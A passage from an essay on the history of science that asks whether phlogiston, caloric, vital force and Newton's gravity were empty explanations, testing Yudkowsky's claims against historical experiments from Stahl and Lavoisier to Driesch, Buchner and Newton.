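It may be unfair to call all of this an error. A patient who learns that her condition has an established name can infer that doctors have probably seen other cases, even if the name means nothing to her. She can also look the name up or ask a specialist about it. Hemmatian and Sloman think people came to rely on common labels because the community often does have useful information. Cruz and Lombrozo suggest that a layperson can treat jargon as a placeholder for what other people understand, and they count a greater willingness to consult experts as a benefit.

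This is a good defence of the habit, but it doesn't justify every rating in the experiments. The participants who read about perreptophobia knew that nobody had any further information about it, and Hemmatian and colleagues checked that people had accepted what the stories said. The participants still preferred the established name. They applied a habit that works well in a clinic to a case where the reason for it was missing.

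Reading jargon can also raise people's expectations of how well they themselves can explain a subject, without improving most of their explanations. In one of the jargon experiments, participants predicted how highly other people would rate their explanations before writing them. They expected higher ratings when they had read a version with jargon. Yet in the subsample the researchers examined, about 78 per cent of the explanations written after reading jargon contained none of it. When 421 other people rated the explanations, those written after reading jargon did no better than those written after reading the plain version. The participants were not overconfident in absolute terms, since they generally expected lower ratings than they received.

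## Phlogiston and caloric

Eighteenth-century chemists worked for decades with "phlogiston", a supposed ingredient of everything that burns, and left detailed records of what they expected from it. The records show that they used it to make definite predictions, some of which succeeded, although Yudkowsky used phlogiston as a model of the fake explanation. Caloric, a supposed fluid of heat, is a harder case for anyone who treats wrong theories as empty, because a physicist used it to calculate the speed of sound correctly even though it didn't exist either.

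### What phlogiston was supposed to do

The German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl (1659–1734) named phlogiston and built a theory of chemistry around it. *The development of problems within the phlogiston theories, 1766–1791* (Blumenthal and Ladyman, 2017) describes his account. Stahl held that burning charcoal releases its phlogiston into the air, producing heat and light, and leaves little ash because charcoal is nearly all phlogiston. Heating tin or lead in air turns the metal into a powder, then called a calx and now called an oxide. Stahl thought that a metal was a calx combined with phlogiston, and that heating the metal drove the phlogiston out. He explained rusting as the same process, only slower. Smelting was the reverse process, in which phlogiston passed from the hot charcoal into the ore and turned it into metal.

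On this account, a flame needs air to absorb the phlogiston it releases. A given amount of air can absorb only so much, so a candle under a jar goes out when the air is saturated. Stahl thought that plants removed phlogiston from the atmosphere, which would explain why fires still burn outdoors.

Stahl also supported the theory with demonstrations. Molten tin forms an ash on its surface, which turns back into tin when a little oil, pitch or tallow is stirred in. Stahl concluded that the fat had supplied the missing phlogiston. In his most famous experiment, he made sulphur from sulphuric acid and charcoal powder. Because sulphur burns and the acid doesn't, something that made things burn seemed to have moved from the charcoal to the acid.

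Phlogiston theory correctly treated burning, rusting and smelting as a single kind of exchange. Later chemists extended it to breathing and plant growth. The science writer Philip Ball calls it the mirror image of the oxygen theory that replaced it, and for many processes a chemist can translate one into the other.

| Process | Phlogiston account | Oxygen account |
|---|---|---|
| Charcoal burns | Phlogiston leaves the charcoal | Oxygen joins the carbon |
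| A metal becomes a calx | Phlogiston leaves the metal | Oxygen joins the metal |
| A smelter heats ore with charcoal | Phlogiston passes from charcoal to ore | Oxygen passes from ore to charcoal |
| A candle dies under a jar | The air is full of phlogiston | Too little oxygen remains |

### Metals that gain weight

The translation fails when the metal is weighed. A metal that has lost an ingredient should weigh less, but 100 grams of tin makes about 127 grams of calx. Chemists knew before Stahl that some metals gain weight when they become calx. One of Stahl's explanations was that a calx is denser than the metal and therefore heavier. That explanation confuses density with weight, and Robert Boyle had already known that calxes are less dense than metals.

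In 1764 a French chemist named Chardenon proposed that phlogiston has "levity", or negative weight, so a metal would get heavier when it lost phlogiston. A critic replied that every astronomer and physicist who believed in universal gravitation would oppose him. In 1772 Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau showed that metals in general gain weight when they form calxes. He suggested that phlogiston makes a metal lighter because phlogiston is lighter than air, much as a cork tied to a stone makes it weigh less under water. This effect is far too small to explain the gain, because buoyancy can reduce a body's weight only by the weight of the air it displaces. 100 grams of tin displaces less than 0.02 grams of air but gains 27 grams when it forms a calx.

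Few chemists adopted negative weight. Chang (2010) points out in *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* that more of them sensibly replied that a metal loses phlogiston and also takes up something heavier from the air. But they disagreed about what the heavier substance was.

### Lavoisier's measurements

The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier began work on the problem in 1772. He heated phosphorus and sulphur with a burning glass in air enclosed over water, and found that they gained weight while the volume of air shrank. *Scientific Pluralism and the Chemical Revolution* (Kusch, 2015) describes three sealed notes that Lavoisier left with the French Academy. In the first he claimed that phosphorus absorbs air, and in the second he added that it releases phlogiston as it does so. In the third he suggested that air alone could explain the result.

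Lavoisier's 1789 textbook describes a fuller experiment with mercury. He kept four ounces of it close to boiling for twelve days in contact with 50 cubic inches of air. A red calx formed, and the air shrank to 42 or 43 cubic inches and would no longer support a flame. He then heated the calx, which weighed 45 grains (about 2.4 grams), more strongly. It gave back 41.5 grains of mercury and 7 or 8 cubic inches of a gas in which a candle burned brilliantly. When he mixed this gas with the spent air, he got something like ordinary air.

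The English chemist Joseph Priestley had already obtained the gas from mercury calx. He called it "dephlogisticated air" because he thought a gas that supported burning so well must have plenty of room for phlogiston. Lavoisier called it oxygen. Mercury calx was awkward for Stahl's account because it turned back into metal with heat alone, whereas a calx was supposed to need charcoal or some other source of phlogiston.

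In 1785 Lavoisier staged a public demonstration that water is a compound. He passed steam through a red-hot gun barrel filled with iron filings, which took up the oxygen and let the hydrogen through. He reported that a pound of water contains 0.86866273 pounds of oxygen and 0.13133727 pounds of hydrogen. The modern figures are 0.888 and 0.112, so his eight-decimal figures were wrong from the second decimal place. Many colleagues who attended were convinced, but phlogiston chemists rightly doubted his precision.

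### Was phlogiston fitted to the results?

Yudkowsky wrote in *Fake Causality* (2007) that phlogiston chemists never predicted that a flame would go out in a closed container. He said they watched it go out and then said the air was saturated with phlogiston. He also argued that no one could use the theory to rule anything out, because "it could explain everything".

He also explained how people could miss the fault. Someone who sees a wet pavement may infer that it has rained. They can't then count the wet pavement as a successful prediction, because they would be using one observation twice. Similarly, the heat of a fire might be a reason to believe in phlogiston, but then it is not also a successful prediction of the theory. Yudkowsky thought that people keep poor track of which observations they have already used as evidence, and remember only that phlogiston makes fire hot.

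This is a good warning about evidence, but the history doesn't support the claim that phlogiston could explain everything. One commenter pointed out that the theory implied that burning substances should lose weight, and that the weight gain of burning metals helped to discredit it. If the theory had allowed every outcome, this gain would not have been a problem, and chemists would have had no need to propose that phlogiston had negative weight.

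Phlogiston theory also led to a successful prediction. In 1783 Priestley believed that "inflammable air", which we call hydrogen, was phlogiston itself, so he expected that a calx heated in this gas would turn to metal without any charcoal. He used a large burning lens to heat minium, a red calx of lead, and it became lead as the gas disappeared. A chemist who took phlogiston to mean only "whatever makes things burn" would have had no reason to try this.

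Lavoisier then found another explanation. Oxygen from the calx had combined with the hydrogen to make water, which Priestley had missed because he had enclosed the gas over water. When Priestley repeated the experiment over mercury, he found the water, so his prediction had come true, but not for the reason he had given.

A later prediction failed. In 1790 and 1791 several German phlogiston chemists claimed that freshly made mercury calx gives off no oxygen, and that Lavoisier must have used old calx that had absorbed moisture. In Kusch's account, which draws on the historian Karl Hufbauer, chemists in Berlin then heated fresh calx many times and always got oxygen. Their opponents replied that the oxygen came from water, and that a careful experimenter who first dried the calx completely would find none. They took any oxygen that appeared as proof that the drying had failed. For some months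 they held the kind of position that Yudkowsky described. In 1793 Sigismund Hermbstädt repeated the experiment before more than a dozen witnesses, partly with calx that his opponents had sent him. The oxygen weighed as much as the calx had lost, and within months most of the resistance had faded.

Yudkowsky's criticism applies better to some of the best chemists who used phlogiston than to the theory itself. Blumenthal and Ladyman argue that Priestley and the English chemist Henry Cavendish usually used phlogiston to interpret experiments afterwards and did not test the consequences. Cavendish suggested in 1766 that the inflammable air he got from metals was their phlogiston. Chemists thought sulphur was sulphuric acid plus phlogiston, so he could have combined the acid with inflammable air and looked for sulphur, but he reported no such attempt. Priestley did test his early idea that inflammable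 air was air loaded with phlogiston. In two tests, he exposed the gas to substances that should have drawn the phlogiston out. Neither test worked, but he kept using phlogiston in his explanations.

Phlogiston had no parts, so it does poorly on the second test for a suspect word. Chemists could still reason with the theory by asking where the phlogiston came from and where it went. It does well on the third test, because Priestley and Cavendish were among the most productive experimenters of the century, and Lavoisier built on what they found.

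### A defence of phlogiston

Chang, a philosopher and historian of science, goes further and argues that chemists had no decisive reason to give phlogiston up when they did. His main complaint is that historians list phlogiston's failures and forget Lavoisier's. Lavoisier thought oxygen was the source of all acidity, and its name means "acid-former". He repeatedly tried and failed to make an acid by burning hydrogen, and didn't notice that he was making water. He also predicted that chemists would one day extract oxygen from hydrochloric acid, which contains none.

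By 1784 Cavendish had a version of phlogiston theory that could account for many of Lavoisier's results. He proposed that hydrogen is water with phlogiston added and oxygen is water with phlogiston removed. Adding oxygen to a body is then equivalent to removing its phlogiston and adding water. In this theory, when steam passes over hot iron, the iron gives phlogiston to the water, which becomes hydrogen. Cavendish wrote that one could hardly decide between the two theories by experiment. Results like these are about equally probable under both theories, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.

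Chang also lists respected chemists who resisted Lavoisier's system or accepted only parts of it. In a later book he argued that science would have gained if chemists had kept phlogiston, because it might have led sooner to the study of chemical energy and of electrons. *Lost in Innovation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats the claim and puts the delay from abandoning phlogiston at decades.

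Kusch replies that the holdouts were few. In France, 45 authors had accepted the core of Lavoisier's system by 1789 and another 24 did so in the 1790s, while six resisted. Three of the people on Chang's list had died by 1786. There was also no single phlogiston theory to preserve, since the chemists Cavendish and Richard Kirwan disagreed about what inflammable air was. Chemists who couldn't repeat every experiment had good reason to consider whose measurements had proved reliable, and Priestley never got stable results when he weighed gases. Chang considers Cavendish's theory of 1784 free of contradictions, but Blumenthal and Ladyman consider it full of them.

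The suggestion about electrons is the weakest part of the defence, because eighteenth-century ideas about phlogiston and electricity conflicted with one another, and nobody can say which later chemists would have pursued. But the case that phlogiston theory had real content doesn't depend on that suggestion. Ladyman (2009), in *Structural Realism versus Standard Scientific Realism*, and Doppelt (2012), in *Does Structural Realism Provide the Best Explanation of the Predictive Success*, both assume that the theory had successes to explain. Ladyman argues that it partly captured how chemical processes are related, which would explain those successes. Doppelt objects that modern chemistry explains them better.

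### Caloric and the speed of sound

Lavoisier rejected phlogiston but had an invisible substance of his own, caloric, a fluid without detectable weight. Its particles repelled one another, so a body expanded as it absorbed caloric, and a liquid that absorbed enough became a gas. Nobody could create or destroy caloric. Some of a body's caloric was free and affected a thermometer. The rest was latent, or hidden, like the heat that melts ice without warming it.

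Caloric theory made predictions that could fail. Lavoisier held that the heat of a fire comes from oxygen gas, which releases its caloric as it condenses into a solid or liquid. Chang notes that gunpowder burns without oxygen gas, because its oxygen is already in a solid, and that burning carbon gives off plenty of heat although the product is a gas.

The theory's greatest success was with sound. Isaac Newton had worked out that sound should travel through air at the square root of the pressure divided by the density. For air at 0 °C this gives

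√(101,325 ÷ 1.293) ≈ 280 metres per second.

The measured speed is about 331 metres per second, so Newton's value was about 15 per cent too low. In the 1713 edition of his *Principia* he accounted for the difference by supposing that sound crosses the solid particles of air instantly, and that water vapour in the air does not carry it. With suitable guesses about the size of the particles and the amount of vapour, he arrived at exactly the speed others had measured. This is a much clearer case of fitting a theory to a known result than most of what the phlogiston chemists did.

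The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found the real fault, which was Newton's assumption that air stays at the same temperature when a sound wave squeezes it. Laplace reasoned that squeezing air releases latent caloric, which warms the air, and that the vibrations are too quick for this caloric to escape. The warm air therefore pushes back harder than Newton had assumed.

To calculate how much harder, Laplace used specific heats. The specific heat of air is the amount of heat that warms a given mass of it by one degree. Air that is free to expand needs about 1.4 times as much as air in a closed vessel. On the caloric theory, the extra becomes latent as the air expands and comes out again when something compresses it. Laplace showed that if a slow squeeze raises the pressure by 1 per cent, an equal but rapid one raises it by about 1.4 per cent. The speed of sound depends on the square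 root of this stiffness, so Newton's figure needs multiplying by √1.4, or about 1.18:

280 × 1.18 ≈ 331 metres per second.

The ratio in Laplace's formula could be measured, so he was not free to choose 1.4. When he published the formula in 1816, the best measurements of specific heat gave a ratio of about 1.5, which made the calculated speed of sound slightly too high. Nicolas Clément and Charles Desormes measured the ratio without using sound. They let air rush briefly into a partly emptied vessel, closed it, and watched the pressure change as the air inside returned to room temperature. Their result, about 1.35, brings the calculated speed within 2 per cent of the true one.

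Physicists still use Laplace's formula, although they no longer think that compression squeezes a hidden fluid out of air. They attribute the warming to the work of compression, which increases the energy of the air's molecules. Laplace relied on more than the fact that compression warms air, because the caloric theory led him to look for the size of the effect in the specific heats. This is a reason to doubt that caloric was an empty explanation.

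### Engines, cannon and paddle wheels

In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot used the caloric theory to study how much work a steam engine could do. He compared the engine to a water wheel, with caloric falling from the hot boiler to the cold condenser and driving the engine without being used up. The best engine could also run backwards, using work to lift caloric from cold to hot.

Suppose someone built an engine that did more work than Carnot's with the same fall of caloric. Its owner could use part of the work to run Carnot's engine backwards and return all the caloric to the boiler. The two engines together could then produce the leftover work forever from nothing. Carnot took this to be impossible, so no engine working between two given temperatures can get more work from the same caloric than a reversible one, whether it uses steam, air or anything else.

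The conclusion is correct, and in 1849 James Thomson used it to make a new prediction while still treating heat as indestructible. Water expands when it freezes, so it can do work by pushing against a weight. Thomson saw that if water froze at the same temperature under any pressure, an engine could do this work without any fall of caloric. He concluded that pressure must lower the freezing point, and calculated a drop of 0.0075 °C per atmosphere. His brother William, later Lord Kelvin, tested this at 16.8 atmospheres, where the predicted drop was about 0.126 °C, and measured about 0.129 °C.

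Evidence against caloric had begun to accumulate half a century earlier. Benjamin Thompson, Count Rumford, supervised the boring of cannon in Munich and noticed how hot the metal became. In an experiment he reported in 1798, horses turned a brass cylinder against a blunt steel borer in a box of cold water. After two and a half hours the water boiled. The supply of heat seemed unlimited, and Rumford argued that a body can't supply an unlimited amount of any material substance. Supporters of caloric could answer that he hadn't shown the supply was unlimited, because he had stopped long before the metal ran out.

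The English physicist James Joule made caloric harder to defend by measuring the work as well as the heat. In his best-known experiment, falling weights turned a paddle wheel in an insulated vessel of water. By 1850 he had found that the work done by a 772-pound weight falling one foot warms a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit. His figure was within 1 per cent of the modern value. Rubbing iron plates together under mercury gave nearly the same result. If friction only released caloric already in the materials, there was no reason for such different materials to release nearly the same amount for the same work.

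Rudolf Clausius, a German physicist, then corrected Carnot's theory. An engine uses up some of its heat by turning it into work. Between a boiler at 100 °C and a condenser at 20 °C, the best possible engine turns about 21 of every 100 units of heat into work and passes on 79. Carnot would have expected all 100 to reach the condenser. Clausius kept Carnot's limit on engines but based it on a different premise, that heat doesn't pass from a cold body to a hot one by itself.

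### False theories and empty ones

Joule could refute caloric because its supporters had claimed that heat cannot be created. The same measurements would not have counted against vital force, because its believers had made no comparable claim about muscles. A theory is false if the world differs from what it implies, and empty if it implies almost nothing about what we should observe. Since an empty theory may never be refuted, a long list of failed predictions is some evidence that a theory had content.

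Someone who suspects that a theory is false can run an experiment, as Hermbstädt did with his mercury calx. But if the theory is empty, another experiment won't help until its supporters say what result would count against it. People can also empty a theory to save it, as the German chemists did. They began with a false claim that anyone could check, and after it failed they added a condition that nobody could show they had met.

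A false theory can remain useful where its error makes no difference. Someone who mixes a litre of water at 80 °C with a litre at 20 °C can treat heat as a fluid that moves from one to the other without loss, and correctly predict that the mixture will settle at about 50 °C. The prediction works because hardly any heat turns into work during mixing.

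## Vital force

Vitalists held that living things depend on something that physics and chemistry leave out. Yudkowsky used this view as his model of a mysterious answer and called the missing element *élan vital*. But the vitalist he quoted was Lord Kelvin, the William Thomson who had tested his brother's prediction about ice, and Kelvin made all the quoted remarks before the French philosopher Henri Bergson introduced the phrase in 1907. The German embryologist Hans Driesch, the best-known vitalist to work in a laboratory, had a third idea, entelechy. Donohue and Wolfe, in *Vitalism and Its Legacy in Twentieth Century Life Sciences and Philosophy*, object to treating vitalism as a single doctrine, and these three ideas differ a good deal in what they ruled out.

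### What Kelvin said

*Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions* opens with three passages by Kelvin, from 1892, 1852 and 1903. In the first, he wrote that life's influence on matter is "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry hitherto entered on". Yudkowsky complained that Kelvin had put the secret of life infinitely beyond the reach of science, but several commenters noticed that this leaves out "hitherto". The word limits Kelvin's claim to science up to 1892, when nobody knew what genes were made of or how a muscle contracts.

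One reply was that Kelvin's next sentence has no such qualifier. In it, he calls free will and the growth of plants from seed infinitely different from "any possible result of the fortuitous concourse of atoms". That claim is permanent, but it is about chance. Someone can deny that atoms falling together at random could make an oak and still expect scientists to find out how one grows.

The quotation also omits Kelvin's suggestion of how the animal body does work. He thought it was probably not a heat engine, but more like an electric motor run from a battery. He was explaining why he had limited his 1851 version of the second law of thermodynamics to "inanimate material agency", a phrase that the forum user hyportnex also picked out in *When was Kelvin's vitalism rejected in physics?*. His reason was that physiologists did not yet know enough to say whether living bodies obey the law.

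The 1852 paper counts most strongly against Yudkowsky's reading. In it, Kelvin concluded that animals have no inherent power of producing mechanical effects. He attributed their heat and motion to chemical action, mainly the slow combustion of food, so he could have answered Yudkowsky's question about whether a moving hand gives off heat. He thought the will only directed particles that were already moving. This claim explained much less, because it gave no way to find out how much directing the will did.

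The 1903 remark fits the charge better. Kelvin was replying to a lecture at the University College Christian Association in London, and reports of his words differ. TodayInSci's *Science is not antagonistic to religion* gives a magazine account in which he said that biologists were coming to "complete acceptance" of a vital principle. *Life and Natural Law* (1903), an article in the Auckland Star, reports him as saying they were "coming round again" to believing in one. In all the reports, he endorses both a vital principle and a creative power, and doesn't say how the principle works. But he probably wasn't proud of not knowing. At a scientific meeting in Glasgow two years earlier, he had complained about "neo-vitalism" and called it unscientific to delight in ignorance.

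### Bergson's élan vital

In *Creative Evolution* (1907), Bergson doubted that natural selection, acting on chance variations, could explain why animals as distantly related as scallops and vertebrates have similar eyes. He proposed that all living things had inherited an impulse from the first life, and that this impulse drove evolution towards new and more complex forms.

Bergson accepted that a "vital principle" might explain very little, but said it was at least "a sort of label affixed to our ignorance". It reminds people of what they don't know, he argued, whereas mechanism encourages them to forget it. This is a good defence of placeholder terms in general, but *élan vital* was a poor placeholder because it gave biologists no idea where to look. The British biologist Julian Huxley joked that one might as well explain a railway engine by its *élan locomotif*. Biologists now use selection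 to explain why distantly related animals have similar eyes, since slightly better vision helps many kinds of animal and only a few designs form a good image.

According to Donohue and Wolfe, Bergson's vitalism differed from Driesch's and arguably opposed it. Driesch thought that every embryo has its own vital principle, whereas Bergson thought that no organism is separate enough from its parents, or from its own cells, to have one to itself.

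### Driesch's sea urchins

In 1888 the German embryologist Wilhelm Roux killed one cell of a two-celled frog embryo with a hot needle, and the other cell grew into half an embryo. Roux concluded that the embryo is a mosaic of parts that develop independently. The German biologist August Weismann suggested that this happens because each cell, as the egg divides, receives only the hereditary material for the part it will form.

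*On the Heuristic Value of Hans Driesch's Vitalism* (Bolduc, 2023) describes a similar experiment that Driesch tried on sea urchins. He shook two-celled embryos in water until the cells came apart. According to the mosaic theory, each cell should have grown into half a larva. At the sixteen-cell stage he saw half-embryos, but the next morning he found complete swimming larvae of half the normal size.

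Roux replied that each cell must carry a reserve of hereditary material for emergencies. Weismann had to suppose that each cell of a worm carried two reserves, one for regrowing a head and one for regrowing a tail. Driesch compared Roux's theory to a pyramid standing on its point, with a guess at the bottom, more guesses above it, and Driesch's own simple results as the heavy base on top.

At first Driesch explained his larvae without a vital force. In 1894 he published a mechanical theory in which every cell has the same nucleus and responds to signals from fixed points in the embryo, such as its poles, so a cell's position decides what it becomes. The next year he cut older embryos in two across the equator, so that each half lost one pole. Both halves healed, and each formed a smaller gut whose three sections had the usual proportions. His theory couldn't explain how a piece that had lost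 some of its fixed points could set up new ones, and in 1899 he abandoned it for vitalism.

Bolduc reconstructs his argument as follows:

1. If an embryo that can do this is not a machine, an entelechy guides it.
2. It is not a machine.
3. Therefore an entelechy guides it.

Driesch supported the second premise with a formula. What a cell X becomes depends on its position *l*, the size *s* of the whole, and a further factor *E*:

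X = f(l, s, E).

He argued that *E* could not be a machine. A machine such as a phonograph stops working when it is cut in half, but many different pieces of the embryo can each form a whole animal. If *E* were a machine, each piece would have to contain all of it, and because the pieces overlap, a single cell would have to be a different component in each of several machines.

Driesch thought that the entelechy was not in space, had no energy, and guided development by suspending chemical reactions that would otherwise take place. Nobody could measure it, and he gave no rule for when it would act. The first premise is also flawed, because a whole embryo might follow laws of its own without any separate agent, as the British emergentists later proposed.

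### How half an embryo can make a whole animal

Later embryologists challenged the second premise by finding out where a cell gets its information. Hans Spemann's team exchanged pieces of tissue between young newt embryos. Tissue that would have become part of the nervous system developed into gills when they moved it to where gills form, and the reverse exchange worked too. Then Hilde Mangold, Spemann's assistant, transplanted a piece from the edge of the opening through which cells move into the embryo's interior. The transplant caused the tissue around it to form a second embryo. At least some of the organizing power was therefore in a particular piece of tissue and could be transplanted with it.

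In 1969 the British biologist Lewis Wolpert restated Driesch's problem as a puzzle about the French flag. A line of cells must form equal blue, white and red stripes, however many cells there are. Suppose the cells at one end keep a chemical's concentration at 1, the cells at the other end keep it at 0, and it falls steadily in between. Every cell follows the same rule, turning blue if the concentration there is above two-thirds, red if it is below one-third, and white otherwise. A line of 300 cells then forms three stripes of 100.

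Cutting the line in half leaves 150 cells on the blue side. They form three stripes of 50 if they can restore the values 1 and 0 at their ends. Otherwise, their concentrations still run from 1 to 0.5, and they form 100 blue cells, 50 white ones and no red. So the model shows, without an agent that surveys the whole, how a piece can make a complete pattern and when it should fail to.

The sea urchin's first division runs from pole to pole, so each of the first two cells gets a full set of genes and some material from both poles. Either can therefore make a larva. When embryologists separated the upper half of an eight-celled embryo from the lower half, the upper cells usually formed a hollow ball with no gut. Nearly every cell contains the whole genome, although Driesch had thought it absurd that every part should contain the whole machine. In the fruit fly, biologists have identified one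 of the chemicals, a protein called Bicoid. It is most concentrated at the head end and switches on different genes at different concentrations.

Wolpert once suggested that Driesch's *E* was the genetic programme. Some theorists of biology reply that "genetic programme" is as animistic as "entelechy", and Wolpert admitted that his original theory "tried to do too much". The complaint is fair when "genetic programme" means only that genes somehow arrange the embryo. It doesn't apply to Bicoid, because an experimenter can remove the protein and see the fly embryo fail to form a head.

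### Urea and yeast juice

Chemistry textbooks usually credit the German chemist Friedrich Wöhler with defeating vitalism. According to them, chemists believed that only a vital force could make the compounds found in plants and animals, until Wöhler made urea, a component of urine, in 1828. Ramberg (2000), in *The Death of Vitalism and the Birth of Organic Chemistry*, surveyed 33 American textbooks published from 1922 to 1996 and found that 30 of them mentioned Wöhler's synthesis of urea.

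Wöhler had been trying to make ammonium cyanate, a salt, but he got white crystals that did not behave like one. Analysis showed that they were urea. This excited chemists because urea and ammonium cyanate contain the same elements in the same proportions, so the difference had to lie in how the elements were combined. Wöhler wrote to his teacher, the Swedish chemist Jöns Jacob Berzelius, that he could make urea "without need of a kidney". He also asked whether this counted as making an organic substance from inorganic ones. He noted that a believer in vital force could say that the ingredients came from animals and still had something organic in them.

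Berzelius congratulated Wöhler on synthesizing urea but said nothing about vital force. In 1837 Berzelius wrote a 26-page introduction to organic chemistry that defended a vital force and never mentioned urea. The physiologist Johannes Müller doubted that urea was a true organic compound. The familiar story that the synthesis refuted vitalism first appeared in print in the 1840s, in Hermann Kopp's history of chemistry, and Wöhler's former student Hermann Kolbe put a fuller version in his 1854 textbook. In 1931 the popular writer Bernard Jaffe embellished the story by having Wöhler try again and again to refute vitalism.

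Ramberg thinks that Wöhler probably had vitalism in mind, and that Kopp and Kolbe may have heard the story from Wöhler or his friends. But Ramberg agrees with earlier historians that one experiment couldn't have refuted vitalism, because chemists meant different things by the word. Many also thought that a chemist might make organic compounds but not organized bodies, such as a leaf or a kidney.

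Eduard Buchner's experiment of 1897 is a better example of a refutation because it tested a clearer claim. Louis Pasteur had argued since about 1860 that yeast turns sugar into alcohol only as part of the life of its cells. Buchner, a German chemist, ground yeast with sand, pressed out the juice and added sugar. The mixture produced carbon dioxide and alcohol, even after he filtered out any remaining cells or added chloroform.

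Buchner named the active substance "zymase". The name described only what the substance did, like Sertürner's "sleep-making principle", but other chemists could now separate the juice into its components. They found that zymase was about a dozen enzymes, proteins that each speed up one step of fermentation. One commenter on *Mysterious Answers to Mysterious Questions* suggested, half seriously, that enzymes were what people had been calling *élan vital*.

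### Did vital force predict anything?

Yudkowsky thought *élan vital* was worse than a fake explanation like phlogiston, because it fitted any observation. Yet the same essay calls Wöhler's synthesis of urea "a major blow" to vitalism. A reader called Roy pointed out that evidence can't count against a theory unless the theory rules something out. He took vitalism to be the false but not worthless claim that chemistry would be no use for studying living processes.

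Yudkowsky called this "a fair point" but granted only that vitalism ruled out finding an ordinary explanation. That concedes too little, because Wöhler and Buchner each did something that some vitalists had said was impossible, even though Wöhler did not explain how the body makes urea and Buchner did not know how zymase worked. But Roy and Yudkowsky both relied on the textbook story about urea, and the later writings of Berzelius, a leading vitalist, show that he did not see the synthesis as a blow to vitalism. Pasteur's claim about yeast would have supported Roy's point better.

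The two sides were partly talking about different things. Vitalists usually claimed that chemistry alone could not do something and that a vital force did it. People could test many of the claims about chemistry, but the claims about a vital force added almost nothing, because no vitalist said how strong the force was, when it would act or what would block it.

| Version | What it ruled out | What happened |
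|---|---|---|
| Only living bodies make organic compounds | Making urea or acetic acid from inorganic materials | Chemists made both |
| Only living cells ferment sugar | Fermentation in juice without cells | Buchner produced it |
| Kelvin's directing will | Almost nothing, since he attributed the energy to food | Nobody found a way to test it |
| Bergson's *élan vital* | Similar eyes arising by selection alone | Biologists explained the eyes without it |
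| Driesch's entelechy | Any mechanism by which part of an embryo forms a whole | Embryologists found such mechanisms |

Vitalists could also narrow their claim each time someone explained part of what it covered, which one commenter suggested as another sign of a mysterious answer. After chemists synthesized urea, a vitalist could say that only more complex compounds required a vital force, and later that only whole cells did. Each change gave up a testable claim, much as the last phlogiston chemists did when they demanded ever drier mercury calx.

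Another reader argued that vitalism may have been a reasonable conjecture before biochemistry. Yudkowsky replied that remembering how sensible a mistake once sounded should teach us that sounding sensible isn't enough. This is good advice, but it doesn't show that vitalists had stopped asking questions.

### Whether vitalism helped research

Some biologists wanted others to stop looking for mechanical explanations of development. In *Chemical embryology*, the biochemist Joseph Needham quotes the biologist J. Arthur Thomson, who called it "a mere impious opinion" that anyone would one day describe development in terms of mechanics. A student who took this seriously would have had a reason not to attempt such a description.

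Driesch's case is harder to judge. Bolduc finds that entelechy led to no new facts, and that Driesch had done the experiments that refuted the mechanical theories before he became a vitalist. But Driesch then stated his problem more precisely to show that no machine could solve it, and others took up the challenge. The American zoologist Charles Child presented his theory of development, based on differences in metabolic rate along the body, as the mechanistic alternative to entelechy. Spemann made the problem one of the main guides for his research, and Wolpert's flag is a simplified version of the same problem.

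It's uncertain how much of this credit belongs to vitalism. Driesch had already written in 1892, while still a mechanist, that a cell's fate depends on its position. Bolduc replies that later biologists were influenced by the version Driesch developed as a proof of entelechy. That version was also partly misleading. Child objected that pieces of real embryos keep some of their earlier differences and regain normal proportions only roughly, and only if they are big enough.

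Bohang Chen argues in *A Historico-Logical Re-assessment of Hans Driesch's Vitalism* (2022) that Driesch's theory should be rejected because it produced no laws of life, not because it was metaphysical. This seems the better objection, because experimenters could have tested a law relating entelechy to what embryos do, even if nobody could observe the entelechy itself. Driesch seems to have accepted that he had no such laws to offer zoologists, writing in 1913 that vitalism "has nothing to do with the progress of zoology" as a pure science.

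## Gravity and the gene: names that preceded mechanisms

Unlike Driesch's entelechy, which had no law to predict its behavior, Isaac Newton's gravity had a precise one. But its cause was unknown, and Newton's critics complained about attraction much as Molière had mocked opium's dormitive virtue.

Leibniz held that a body moves naturally only when another body touches and pushes it. In a letter of 1711, which a London journal printed the next year, he allowed people to call gravity an occult quality if they meant by it a mechanism they didn't yet know. If they meant that bodies attract one another without any mechanism, he considered it unreasonable. Elsewhere he compared such powers to a "horodictic" (time-telling) faculty by which a clock tells the time without wheels.

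Newton replied in the *General Scholium*, an essay he added to the second edition of the *Principia* in 1713. He wrote that he had not yet been able to deduce the reason for gravity's properties from the phenomena, and that he would not invent hypotheses ("hypotheses non fingo"). The Latin text lists occult qualities among the hypotheses he was excluding. Elsewhere in the *Principia*, he denied that he was calling gravity essential to bodies. He went further in a private letter of 1693, calling it absurd that one body could act on another through a vacuum with nothing in between. He and Leibniz therefore agreed that something remained to be explained.

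Newton also said that the unknown cause must reach the centres of the Sun and planets without weakening, and must act in proportion to the quantity of matter in a body, not the surface area of its particles, as mechanical causes usually do. This counts against explaining gravity by a stream of tiny particles that push on whatever they hit, because a hollow ball and a solid one of the same size would then weigh about the same.

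The rival theory did have a mechanism. The French philosopher René Descartes had proposed that a whirlpool, or vortex, of fine matter carries the planets around the Sun. The *General Scholium* opens by attacking this idea. Each planet slows down as it moves away from the Sun, and to match this, the vortex's period of rotation would have to grow with the square of the distance. But from one planet to another, the period grows only with the distance to the power of 1.5. Saturn is about 9.5 times as far from the Sun as Earth, so the first rule would give it a year of about 91 Earth years, while the second gives the correct figure of about 29.5. The same vortex can't follow both rules, so the theory fails even though its mechanism is easy to picture.

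### The Moon and the apple

Under Newton's law, gravity weakens with the square of the distance, and Newton tested this on the Moon. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as an apple on a tree is, so the Earth's pull should be 60 × 60, or 3,600, times weaker there. An apple falls about 4.9 metres in its first second. Since the distance fallen grows with the square of the time, a body falls 3,600 times as far in a minute as in a second. The two factors cancel, so the Moon should fall about 4.9 metres in a minute.

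The Moon "falls" in the sense that its path bends towards the Earth and away from a straight line. It is about 384,400 kilometres away and goes round once in 27.3 days, which makes its speed about 1,023 metres per second. Its acceleration towards the Earth is the square of its speed divided by the distance:

1,023² ÷ 384,400,000 ≈ 0.00272 metres per second per second.

The Moon therefore falls ½ × 0.00272 × 60² ≈ 4.9 metres in a minute. Newton worked in Paris feet and got a little over 15 for both the Moon's fall in a minute and an apple's fall in a second.

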